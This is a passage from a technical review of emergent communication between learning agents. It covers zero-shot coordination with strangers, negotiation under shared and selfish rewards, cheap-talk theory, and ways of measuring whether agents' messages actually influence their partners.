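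| Share of possible links | Success between communities |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42.1% |
| 15% | 51.1% |
| 20% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 66.3% |

Increasing the links between communities beyond 20% made almost no difference to success, but the frequency of contact did. With 20% of the links and half as many games between communities as within them, success was only 52.4%.

When one community was clearly larger, both ended up with something very close to the larger community's original code. When they were about equal in size, they developed a mixture of the two codes. Graesser and colleagues compare the mixtures to creoles, languages that arise from contact between others, because they were simpler than the original codes. They measure simplicity by the entropy of an agent's messages, which reflects how many ways the agent has of expressing the same thing. A drop in entropy may therefore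 mean fewer synonyms rather than a simpler grammar.

Five communities linked in a chain developed something like a range of dialects. Agents understood neighbouring communities almost as well as their own, but communities at opposite ends of the chain understood each other at close to chance level. When every community was linked to every other, these differences disappeared.

### Testing agents with strangers

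A common code within a community doesn't help an agent from outside it. Cross-play tests this by pairing agents that did not train together. (Graesser and colleagues use the word for play between trained partners, which most researchers now call self-play.) Suppose two pairs each learn a code for the same ten objects. A typical result would be:

| | Listener from pair 1 | Listener from pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
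| **Speaker from pair 1** | 100% | 10% |
| **Speaker from pair 2** | 10% | 100% |

With $S$ trained pairs, the average scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2),$$

where $J$ is the score of a pairing and $\pi_i^1$ and $\pi_i^2$ are the two agents in pair $i$. In the table, $\overline{SP}$ is 100% and $\overline{XP}$ is 10%.

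Conversations with several rounds leave more room for mismatches. In the fruit game, one pair might have the agent with the fruit describe it first, while another pair starts with the tools. If agents from different pairs play together and each waits for the other's description, neither gets the information it needs. Continuing the game can mean "my first tool has a round end" to one agent and nothing to another. An agent that expects short conversations may choose a tool before its partner has sent the second half of a description. If who opens, what continuing means and when to stop were independent conventions, each with two equally likely versions, two strangers would agree on all three only one time in eight, even if they used the same words.

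Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how well separately trained agents play together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Agents from a leading training method scored 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with separately trained ones. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

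### Training with many partners

Training with more partners prepares agents for strangers only if those partners stay different from one another. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. A whole population can also settle on one of these levers, while another population settles on a different one. Strangers who pick at random among the nine average only 0.11, so they would do better to choose the tenth. Hu and colleagues also tried population training in Hanabi, and it did not produce high cross-play scores.

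*Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) gives a similar explanation. Agents in a population start out different, but they adapt to each other with enough training until they share the same arbitrary conventions. Population training did help the sketching agents mentioned earlier communicate with strangers, perhaps because a sketch has to resemble its subject and is therefore less arbitrary than a symbol.

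More recent populations are much larger. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents that switched roles succeeded in 98.97% of games in a population of 10, 97.4% in one of 100 and 95.89% in one of 1,000. Each agent played about 100,000 games regardless of population size. These scores within a population show that a thousand agents can learn to understand each other, but not whether a newcomer would understand them.

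As in Task & Talk, newcomers can learn an existing code if they have enough time. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three agents came to use signals in nearly the same way, and the group converged again after a fourth joined.

### Randomizing the code

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes arbitrary conventions useless during training. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game without changing it, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. The agents maximise

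$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set $\Phi$. If red and blue may have changed places for the partner, an agent can't rely on "red means discard". In the lever game, this leads both agents to the lever that pays 0.9. The Hanabi scores were:

| Training method | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
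| Standard, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The best Other-Play agent also scored higher with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 with their training partners, 17.36 with separately trained Other-Play agents, and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human players.

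*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) uses several messages per game to let agents that have not trained together agree on a code before they need it. A teacher and a student both see three items in turn, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then the teacher alone sees one of the items again and sends a symbol to identify it. There are $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ codes that give each item its own symbol, so separately trained agents with fixed codes will rarely agree.

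Agents with ordinary training ignored the naming phase and relied on a fixed code. They always succeeded when paired with themselves, but were right only 39% of the time with agents they had not trained with, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Cope and Schoots then scrambled the symbols in a new way for each game, so the student could no longer memorise a code and had to learn each game's code from the naming phase. Success with unfamiliar agents rose to 96%.

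In another version, the program replaced some of the teacher's symbols at random. When it replaced 30% of them, the agents were right with strangers 98% of the time. Replacing all of them reduced this to 49%, because the teacher never learned to choose distinct symbols itself.

These results show that extra rounds can help strangers as well as confuse them. But the game has only three items, and it always starts with a naming phase in which both agents see them. In most conversations, agents would have to notice a mismatch for themselves and decide to spend time fixing it.

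### How well agents now work with strangers

Researchers usually test cross-play, or how well separately trained agents play together, by running the same program several times from different random starting points. This might make cross-play look too easy, because independent developers would write different programs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 versions of Other-Play in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, and separately trained agents from the same version scored 4.89, a difference within the margin of error. Using the same program therefore seems reasonable here, but the study covers only one game and doesn't show how Other-Play agents would do with partners trained by another method.

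Language models already share English, so they can explain their conventions to a new partner, but they don't always do so. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each agent saw about half the squares, and both had to agree on every move. The score was the share of the shortest route that they completed. Nearly all the models scored lower when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map. Two copies of Grok 3 failed because one gave coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. The mismatch was easy to miss because the start and goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order.

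Working with a different model was often harder still. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. There were exceptions. For example, two other models scored slightly higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with their own copies. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Scores also depended on who spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when it went second. o3 opened by defining the coordinates, giving its starting position and asking for the missing squares, but when it went second it partly copied its partner's looser format and planned only the next few moves. A single opening message from o3 improved the scores of weaker models that then continued without it, but bringing o3 in later helped less the longer two weak models had already been talking.

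## Negotiation: talk between agents with different interests

In every game so far, the two agents won or lost together, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. A buyer and a seller both gain if they reach a deal, but each wants better terms, and a buyer who admits how much she wants the goods may end up paying more.

Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, studied this kind of conversation with two neural networks that divide a pool of items. The game runs as follows:

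1. The program draws a pool with up to five units each of three kinds of item.
2. It gives each agent a private value for each kind, from 0 to 10 per unit.
3. The agents take turns, starting with agent A. On its turn, an agent can accept the other's last proposal, which ends the game. Otherwise it makes its own proposal, which states how many units of each kind it would keep. The other agent would get the rest.
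4. The program cuts the negotiation off after a random number of turns, between 4 and 10. If the agents have not agreed by then, both get 0.

The turn limit is random because, if both agents knew which turn was the last, whoever made the final offer could demand nearly everything, and the other would have to choose between very little and nothing.

The researchers varied what the agents could exchange. When the proposal channel is open, each agent sees the other's proposals, which are binding once accepted. When it is closed, the agents still make proposals, but each has to accept or refuse the other's proposal without seeing it. When the message channel is open, the agents exchange strings of symbols that have no meaning at first and are not binding, so they are cheap talk. Some pairs had both channels and some had neither.

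### How shared and selfish rewards rank the same deals

Cao and colleagues also varied the reward. A self-interested agent earns the value of its own share, while a prosocial agent earns the combined value of both shares.

One of the published games has a pool of four units of one kind, five of another and one of a third. Call them peppers, cherries and a strawberry. A values them at 1, 7 and 9 per unit, and B at 7, 0 and 10. Some of the possible outcomes are:

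| A keeps | B gets | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Cherries and strawberry | Peppers | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| Cherries | Peppers and strawberry | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| Nothing | Everything | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| *No deal* | *No deal* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If agent A is self-interested, it prefers the deals in the order shown, from top to bottom. If agent B is self-interested, it likes all the deals worth 38 to it equally, because it doesn't value cherries. If both agents are prosocial, they agree that the deal with a total of 73 is best.

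The strawberry is worth 9 to A and 10 to B, so a prosocial A should give it up, but only if it knows B's value. A prosocial B has good reason to report that value accurately. A self-interested B would want A to think B needed the strawberry badly, whether or not that was true, and a self-interested A would keep the strawberry if it could.

In the published game, both agents were prosocial and had only the message channel. Agent A first planned to keep the cherries and the strawberry, but after a message from agent B, it planned to keep only the cherries, which was the best possible division.

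### What the agents achieved

Both agents learned by REINFORCE, each from its own reward, over 500,000 batches of 128 games. The table shows the total value of their deals as a percentage of the highest possible total, averaged over 20 training runs, with the average number of turns in brackets:

| Reward | Proposals only | Messages only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 87% (3.6) | 75% (5.4) | 87% (3.4) | 77% (3.0) |
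| Prosocial | 93% (3.1) | 99% (3.7) | 92% (3.0) | 95% (2.3) |

These percentages look high partly because even bad divisions score well on this measure. A random value between 0 and 10 averages 5, and the higher of two such values averages about 6.8, so giving the whole pool to one agent yields about 73% of the maximum. A prosocial agent with no information about its partner can reach about 93% by keeping the kinds of item it values at 6 or more and giving away the rest.

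So the 75% that self-interested agents scored with messages is roughly what they would get if one of them always took everything, and this is what happened. The agents asked for the whole pool on every turn, and the winner switched back and forth between A and B during training. Their messages were mostly one repeated symbol, whatever the items were, which is a pooling equilibrium, as in Lewis's game.

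Self-interested agents did much better when they could see each other's proposals. Their shares were roughly equal, and each agent received more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. People in a similar game run by Mike Lewis and colleagues averaged 60%. The agents also made concessions. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, agent A opened by asking for four strawberries, although there was only one. Agent B proposed a division worth 30 to A, A countered with one worth 52 to itself, and B raised its offer to one worth 37 to A and 35 to B.

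Prosocial agents came close to perfect play with messages alone. To find out what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' private values from the messages and the item pool:

| Pair | A's values predicted correctly | B's values predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 21% | 25% |
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% |
| *Without the messages or the pool* | 20% | 20% |

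In the prosocial pairs, B reported its values and A worked out the division. Their dialogue became largely a one-way code, as in Task & Talk, although the rules treat the two agents almost identically. This does little harm here, since A needs only B's values to find the best deal.

The proposal channel was less useful to prosocial agents, who scored slightly lower with it than without any communication. Proposals did help when Cao and colleagues always allowed ten turns, and the researchers suspect that the agents were learning to use them as a code. Proposals make a poor code because there are only $6^3 = 216$ of them, compared with about 1,330 possible sets of private values, and because a partner may accept a coded proposal as a real one.

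### When a prosocial agent meets a selfish one

Sharing a reward gives agents a reason to be honest, but it also makes them easy to exploit. Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, in which either one or five members were prosocial, and then tested it against the prosocial members. Self-interested agents trained this way earned between 76% and 100% of the maximum.

Agents did better when they could identify their partner. For example, in a community with one prosocial member, a self-interested agent A with only the proposal channel earned 81% without name tags and 96% with them.

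Prosocial and self-interested agents rank deals differently, which helps explain this. In the strawberry game, if A insists on keeping everything, a prosocial B earns 48 by agreeing and 0 by refusing, so it should agree. A self-interested B earns 0 either way, so it loses nothing by holding out for a better offer. Training agents on a shared reward is therefore a good way to get them to communicate, but it doesn't prepare them for partners with other goals.

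### How much a biased speaker can convey

Economists have a theory of when cheap talk is believable. Its standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, has one speaker and one listener, and Wolitzky (2024) works through it in *Lecture 4*, from a course on game theory at MIT. Imagine an adviser who knows the right amount $\theta$ to spend on a project, and a client who doesn't. The amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The client chooses an amount $a$, and their losses are

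$$\text{client: } (a - \theta)^2, \qquad \text{adviser: } (a - \theta - b)^2.$$

The client wants to spend exactly $\theta$, while the adviser wants to spend slightly more. The bias $b$ measures how far their interests diverge.

If the client believed every figure, the adviser would overstate each one by $b$, so the client can trust only vague reports. In equilibrium, the adviser reports only which of several intervals contains $\theta$, and the client spends the midpoint of that interval. When $\theta$ is on the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must like both reports equally, or it would misreport when $\theta$ is near the boundary. This requires each interval to be $4b$ longer than the one below it.

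With a bias of 0.1, the intervals run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, so the client spends either 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that the right amount is 0.3 would like the client to spend 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. A third interval would not fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2.

In general, $N$ intervals fit only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. The number of different reports the client can believe therefore falls quickly as the bias grows:

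| Bias | Most intervals possible |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

A single interval means the adviser conveys nothing. Economists call this babbling, and it is always an equilibrium, even when the two have identical interests.

Cao and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel as finding that no communication should be expected once interests diverge "by a finite amount". This is true only when the divergence exceeds a threshold, which is 0.25 in this version of the model. Below it, the theory allows partial communication.

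A heavily biased speaker can still be believable when talking about several things at once. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and cares only about making a sale. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer can instead take an outside option drawn from the same range. The seller knows the values of the products but not the outside option. If the seller praises both products, the buyer learns nothing. But the seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, and naming it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The negotiation game has three kinds of item, so "I would rather have cherries than peppers" might be believable even where "I need everything badly" is not.

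### How a second round helps

In the adviser's problem, the client has no private information, so it seems that a reply could add nothing. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, nevertheless showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed. They described the outcomes that such conversations make possible in any two-person game of this kind. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, found improvements in Crawford and Sobel's own model. Wolitzky gives a version of their method for a bias of 0.1:

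1. The adviser says whether the right amount is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the client spends 0.1 and the conversation ends.
2. If it is above, a lottery decides whether they go on, which they do with probability 5/9. If they stop, the client spends 0.6.
3. If they go on, the adviser says whether the amount is below or above 0.4, and the client spends 0.3 or 0.7.

The two agents can run the lottery themselves. Each agent names a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, then they add the numbers and divide by 9. If the remainder is 0 to 4, they go on. Neither can influence the result as long as the other picks at random.

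The lottery gives the adviser a reason to be honest. Suppose the right amount is 0.2, so the adviser would like to spend 0.3. If the conversation always continued, saying "above" and then "below 0.4" would get exactly 0.3, and even an adviser who knew the amount was slightly under 0.2 would say "above". With the lottery, saying "above" carries a 4/9 chance of ending up at 0.6, so the expected loss is $\tfrac49 \times 0.3^2 = 0.04$, the same as the loss of $0.2^2$ from saying "below" and getting 0.1.

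The client's average loss falls from 0.0308 with the best single message to 0.0300. It would be 0.0833 with no information, so nearly all the benefit comes from the single message.

Extra rounds matter more when the bias is larger. Between 0.25 and $1/\sqrt{8}$ (about 0.35), a single message can't convey any information, but a conversation still can. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) studied biases from 1/8 to $1/\sqrt{8}$ and found that each further round allows a better outcome, however many came before. Their proof covers one family of conversations in this model. They also remark that most economists view long cheap talk the way they view tightrope walking, as "admirable, but knife-edge".

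REINFORCE is unlikely to find strategies this delicate, and the rules of the negotiation game are also an obstacle. The agents speak in turn, so whichever named its number later could choose the outcome of the lottery. Both agents also have private values, whereas these results are about conversations in which only one side has private information.

### Did the game or the learning method cause the failure?

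The game's rules are enough to explain why self-interested agents fail when they see only each other's messages. Suppose A accepts whenever B's message suggests a generous offer. A can't see B's proposal, so its decision can't depend on what B asks for. B therefore does best to send a generous-sounding message and ask for everything it values. A would do best to do the same in B's position. No learning algorithm that maximises each agent's own reward in a single game could make fair division stable under these rules.

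The conflict of interest is only part of the reason, since self-interested agents with the same conflict still reach reasonable deals when their proposals are visible. They can do this because an agent can refuse an offer it doesn't like. Krishna and Morgan's *Cheap Talk* (2018) lists contracts among the ways to get better information from a biased expert, and a visible, binding proposal serves partly as a contract.

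Cao and colleagues' pairs with both channels are a better test of the learning method, because the rules there allow honest talk to benefit both agents. Suppose the pool contains one pepper and one cherry. A values both at 5, while B values one of them at 5 and the other at 0. A has one offer left and will keep one item. If A has to guess which one B wants, B refuses half the time, and each agent earns 2.5 on average. If B can say which one it wants, each earns 5, so B has nothing to gain by lying, even though both agents are entirely selfish.

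Self-interested pairs scored 87% with both channels and 87% with proposals alone, so messages added nothing measurable. Prosocial pairs scored 99% with messages alone but only 92% with both channels, although they could have ignored the proposals and used the messages exactly as before. Their interests were identical, so training must have failed to find a better solution. Cao and colleagues suspect this too, and suggest that proposals, which have a meaning from the start, lead the agents into a strategy that is hard to leave. The same could have happened to the self-interested pairs, so selfishness may not explain their result.

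Cao and colleagues offer another explanation, that their agents have no memory of earlier games. An agent that lies about an offer therefore can't be punished in the next negotiation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each time whether to cooperate or betray each other, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation that fails in a single game. Repetition might make cheap talk more trustworthy in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

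### Communication under partial competition

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether ordinary learning methods still work when agents' interests conflict. They reported that the machine learning literature at the time contained only negative results for competing agents. They adapted the sender-receiver game so that they could vary the conflict from none to total.

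The sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, a fixed number of degrees apart. The sender knows both targets and sends a message. The receiver then picks a point on the circle, and each agent's loss is the distance between that point and its own target. If the receiver ignores the message, each agent loses 90 degrees on average.

If the targets are 60 degrees apart, both agents can gain from communicating. Even if the receiver lands exactly on its own target, the sender loses only 60 instead of 90. If the targets are 180 degrees apart, the two losses always add up to 180, so one agent can gain only at the other's expense.

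Noukhovitch and colleagues found that standard training algorithms can produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict, not only between fully cooperative ones. The more the agents' interests overlapped, the more they communicated, which fits the general pattern in Crawford and Sobel's theory.

The researchers also studied a version of Cao and colleagues' negotiation in which agent A hides its proposals. They concluded that messages become useful in this version only if both agents benefit from them. Self-interested agents did learn to use the messages after the researchers changed the rule for how a negotiation ends, so the original failure probably had more to do with the game than with a general inability of selfish learners to communicate. This result doesn't explain why the pairs with both channels gained nothing from messages.

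Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation. Suppose the targets on the circle are 120 degrees apart and the sender's messages lead the receiver straight to the sender's target. The sender loses nothing, while the receiver loses 120, which is 30 more than if it had ignored the messages. The receiver would still score high on a test for positive listening, because the messages strongly affect what it does. When interests are opposed, researchers therefore also have to check whether each agent does better with the messages than without them. This is easiest in small matrix games, where a table lists every payoff.

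## Matrix games with messages: measuring whether anyone listens

In a matrix game, each player picks an action, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. Lowe and colleagues added messages to such games to find out whether agents that can both talk and act really respond to each other's messages. Their game runs as follows:

1. The program fills two payoff tables with random numbers, one table for each agent. Both agents see both tables.
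2. The program picks one agent at random to speak first, and that agent sends a symbol.
3. The other agent sees the symbol and sends one back.
4. Both agents act at the same moment, and each gets the payoff that its own table lists for that pair of actions.

The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions each, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols. Messages were cheap talk, and the agents' interests overlapped only partly. Both learned by REINFORCE over 250,000 games.

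Lowe and colleagues used random tables to give the agents something to communicate about. When every game used the same table, the agents never learned to communicate. One fixed table was the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to go out together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. The player whose preference is met gets 2, the other gets 1, and both get 0 if they go to different places. The average reward was 1.5, which is what agents get if every pair settles on one of the two joint outings. The agents coordinated by habit, and their messages carried no information about their actions. With a new table in every game, an agent's next move is harder to predict, so a message about it might be useful.

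### What messages reveal about the speaker

An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. One measure of this is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$\text{SC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a, m)\,\log\frac{p(a, m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. Suppose an agent has two symbols and two actions, and 100 games give these counts:

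| | Plays "up" | Plays "down" |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends A** | 40 | 10 |
| **Sends B** | 10 | 40 |

Each symbol and each action occurs half the time, so

$$\text{SC} = 2 \times 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.19.$$

The score would be 0 if the symbol revealed nothing about the action, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it always identified the action.

Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures then in use and found that most concerned signalling. Some researchers also reported message entropy, which measures neither signalling nor listening. If an agent always sends the same symbol, its messages have low entropy and convey no information.

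### What the listener does with a message

Positive listening means that messages change what the receiving agent does. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used a measure called instantaneous coordination, which applies the formula above to one agent's message and the other agent's next action, again by counting over many games.

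This can miss a perfectly attentive listener. Suppose the payoffs make "up" the best reply to A and "down" the best reply to B in half of the games, and the reverse in the other half. A listener that always gives the best reply plays "up" half the time after A and half the time after B, so its actions look unrelated to the messages when averaged over all games.

Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC), which compares the possible messages within a single game:

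1. Generate a new game.
2. For each possible message $m$, look up the probability $p(m)$ that the speaker sends it.
3. Give the listener each message in turn, keeping everything else the same, and read off its action probabilities $p(a \mid m)$.
4. Work out the listener's average behaviour, $p(a) = \sum_m p(a \mid m)\,p(m)$.
5. Compute the mutual information for this game, then average over $T$ games:

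$$\text{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{games}}\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\,p(a \mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the speaker sends A or B equally often. In one game the listener plays "up" 90% of the time after A and 10% after B, and in another game it does the reverse. Its average behaviour is 50–50 in both, and each game contributes

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

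The CIC is therefore 0.37, while instantaneous coordination is 0. A listener that ignored the messages would score 0 on both.

Because the formula weights messages by how often the speaker sends them, CIC is 0 when the speaker always sends the same symbol, even if the listener would react strongly to a different one. Bouchacourt and Baroni avoided this in the fruit game by weighting all symbols equally.

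### Consistent messages that had no effect

With random payoff tables, the agents seemed to communicate. Their messages predicted their own next actions far better than random symbols would, and in one pair that the researchers examined, an agent clearly signalled its intended move. Lowe and colleagues then trained agents under three other conditions. The table shows speaker consistency in each:

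| Training | 2×2 tables | 4×4 tables | 8×8 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Every message replaced by a random one before it arrives | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, no information could pass between the agents, yet their messages predicted their actions about as well as before. Rewards hardly changed either, averaging 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones in the 2×2 games.

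The causal measure agrees, although the published figures are easy to misread. By the printed formula, a listener that ignores all messages should score 0. The reported scores instead have floors of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols. The calculation evidently included a constant that the printed algorithm lacks, so only the distance from the floor matters:

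| Tables | Floor | Average CIC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 |
| 4×4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 |

Messages had only a tiny true effect in the 2×2 games, and in 89% of those games the score was within 2% of the floor. So 1.408 is not good evidence of much more listening than signalling.

The signalling arose because each agent used the same hidden layers for both outputs, with one final layer for the action and another for the message. For the agent to choose well, the hidden layers have to separate games by the action it should take. A message layer that takes their output as input will tend to produce different symbols for different actions, even with random weights. This is why speaker consistency remained when the researchers left the message output untrained, and mostly disappeared when a separate network produced the messages.

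The agents had little reason to use these accidental signals, because both could see both payoff tables. Lowe and colleagues trained further networks to predict an agent's action, with and without its message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, so the message added little information beyond the payoff tables.

An agent whose weights on incoming messages are all zero can't be listening, but nonzero weights don't show that it is. In these experiments, the listener's weights on messages were about as large as its weights on the payoff table, although the messages had almost no effect.

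### Memory and private information

Lowe and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that remembered the messages and actions of the previous five rounds. They also switched to a learning method that takes later rewards into account. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.169 with normal messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks. Memory of past rounds therefore did not make the signals useful, though both agents still saw new payoff tables each time.

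The result applies less directly to games with private information, such as Task & Talk, where an agent can't do well without its partner's knowledge. An accidental link between an agent's messages and its actions could still appear in these games, since Lowe and colleagues expect one wherever the two outputs share layers. But the messages would no longer be redundant, so the listener would have a reason to use them.

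Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested how much messages help when only one agent knows the goal. They used three tasks with simulated robots, and compared a code that the agents learned with one that the researchers designed. Both codes allowed two bits per decision. The table shows average success over 25 training runs:

| Task | No messages | Learned code | Designed code |
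|---|---|---|---|
| A drone directs a ground vehicle | 0.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Two arms move a bar that they hold by friction | 49.4% | 56.2% | 93.6% |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The humanoids didn't need messages because each could feel through the object where the other was going. Their messages were redundant for much the same reason as those in the matrix games, even though one agent had private information. (The 0% for the silent vehicle exaggerates the value of messages, since a hand-written controller without messages succeeded 24% of the time.)

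With the two arms, the designed code showed that messages could help a great deal, but the learned code was not significantly better than silence. So private information can make communication valuable without making it easy to learn.

### Silencing a channel or swapping its messages

Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it, then comparing their scores. They warn against switching off the channel after training to see whether the score drops, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. A network that has received a symbol in every training game may fail when it gets zeros instead, even if the symbols never carried any information. Their own formal definition of positive listening has the same weakness, because it compares the agent's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after a string of zeros.

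Cope and Schoots suggest a stricter definition, based on how many other messages would have led the listener to act differently. A listener that only distinguishes a symbol from silence scores low.

Another option is to substitute a real message from a different game, so the receiver gets a familiar type of input with the wrong content. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues did this in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), using two language models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. The models exchanged short lists of numbers through a channel trained with supervision, so this was not emergent communication. In one test, each model had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question with eight options. The receiving model was right 72.6% of the time without messages, 80.8% with the correct ones and 46.8% with messages from other questions.

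The 34-point gap between correct and swapped messages shows that the receiver used their content. The gap overstates how much the channel helped, because a wrong message misleads a receiver that relies on it. Correct messages gave a benefit of only 8.2 points over no messages, and that comparison has the weakness of any silencing test.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adds another control, in which the receiver gets a message it generated itself with the same amount of computation. If this message helps as much as the other agent's, the benefit came from the extra computation and not from the other agent.

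Some measures of listening use only observed messages and actions, without intervening. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. But messages can predict actions without influencing them. If both agents see the same danger, one may send a warning while the other runs away because of what it saw itself, and the warning will still predict the escape.

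*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) counts how often an agent makes a wrong decision and corrects it after messages arrive. This measures useful influence, but it requires a task with known right answers and an agent that can decide both before and after receiving messages.

### Messages that matter several turns later

The CIC as defined above measures a message's effect on only the listener's next action. Suppose a speaker tells a listener to turn left at the end of a corridor three steps long. The listener's next three moves are the same whatever the message, so the one-step score is 0, although the message determines where the listener ends up. The naming game of Cope and Schoots has the same structure, because the teacher's first three symbols matter only when the student has to read a later one.

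Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a small sample of messages and comparing the listener's behaviour over a longer period, but they leave the details to later work. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a measure that takes in all earlier messages at once:

$$\text{CIC}(x_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a_t \mid x_t)\;\|\;\bar\pi(a_t \mid x'_t)\big)$$

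Here $x_t$ is everything the listener has seen, done and heard up to time $t$, and $x'_t$ is the same history without the messages. The policy $\pi$ gives the listener's actual action probabilities, and $\bar\pi$ predicts them from $x'_t$. The program computes $\bar\pi$ by replacing the messages with zeros, but it also trains the network to make good predictions from those zeros, which reduces the problem with unfamiliar inputs. In the corridor example, the score would be high at the turn, because $\bar\pi$ can't predict which way the listener will go.

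This measure doesn't show which message influenced the listener. It can also miss influence that the listener's earlier moves reveal. Once the listener has turned left, an observer can predict its next steps from its position, so the score falls again even though the listener turned because of the message.

To measure the effect of one message, a researcher has to change only that message and let the rest of the conversation run. This takes many extra games, and the result is still rarely used as a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that explicit credit for single messages, based on what would have happened without them, was the rarest kind of credit among the methods it compared.

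Another experiment by Gazzaev and colleagues shows when an early message is necessary. One agent knew which of ten codes it needed, and the other had the list of codes but didn't know which one to look up. The pair succeeded every time when they could exchange a request and a reply. When they could exchange messages only once, just before the final answer, they succeeded 10.8% of the time, about the same as without messages, because the second agent had no chance to look up the right code.

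On the science questions, the agents did better with a single late exchange (87.8%) than with four exchanges (80.8%). Each agent could work on its own fact without hearing from the other, and Gazzaev and colleagues suspect that half-finished messages interfered with this work. More rounds helped only when one agent's contribution depended on an earlier message.

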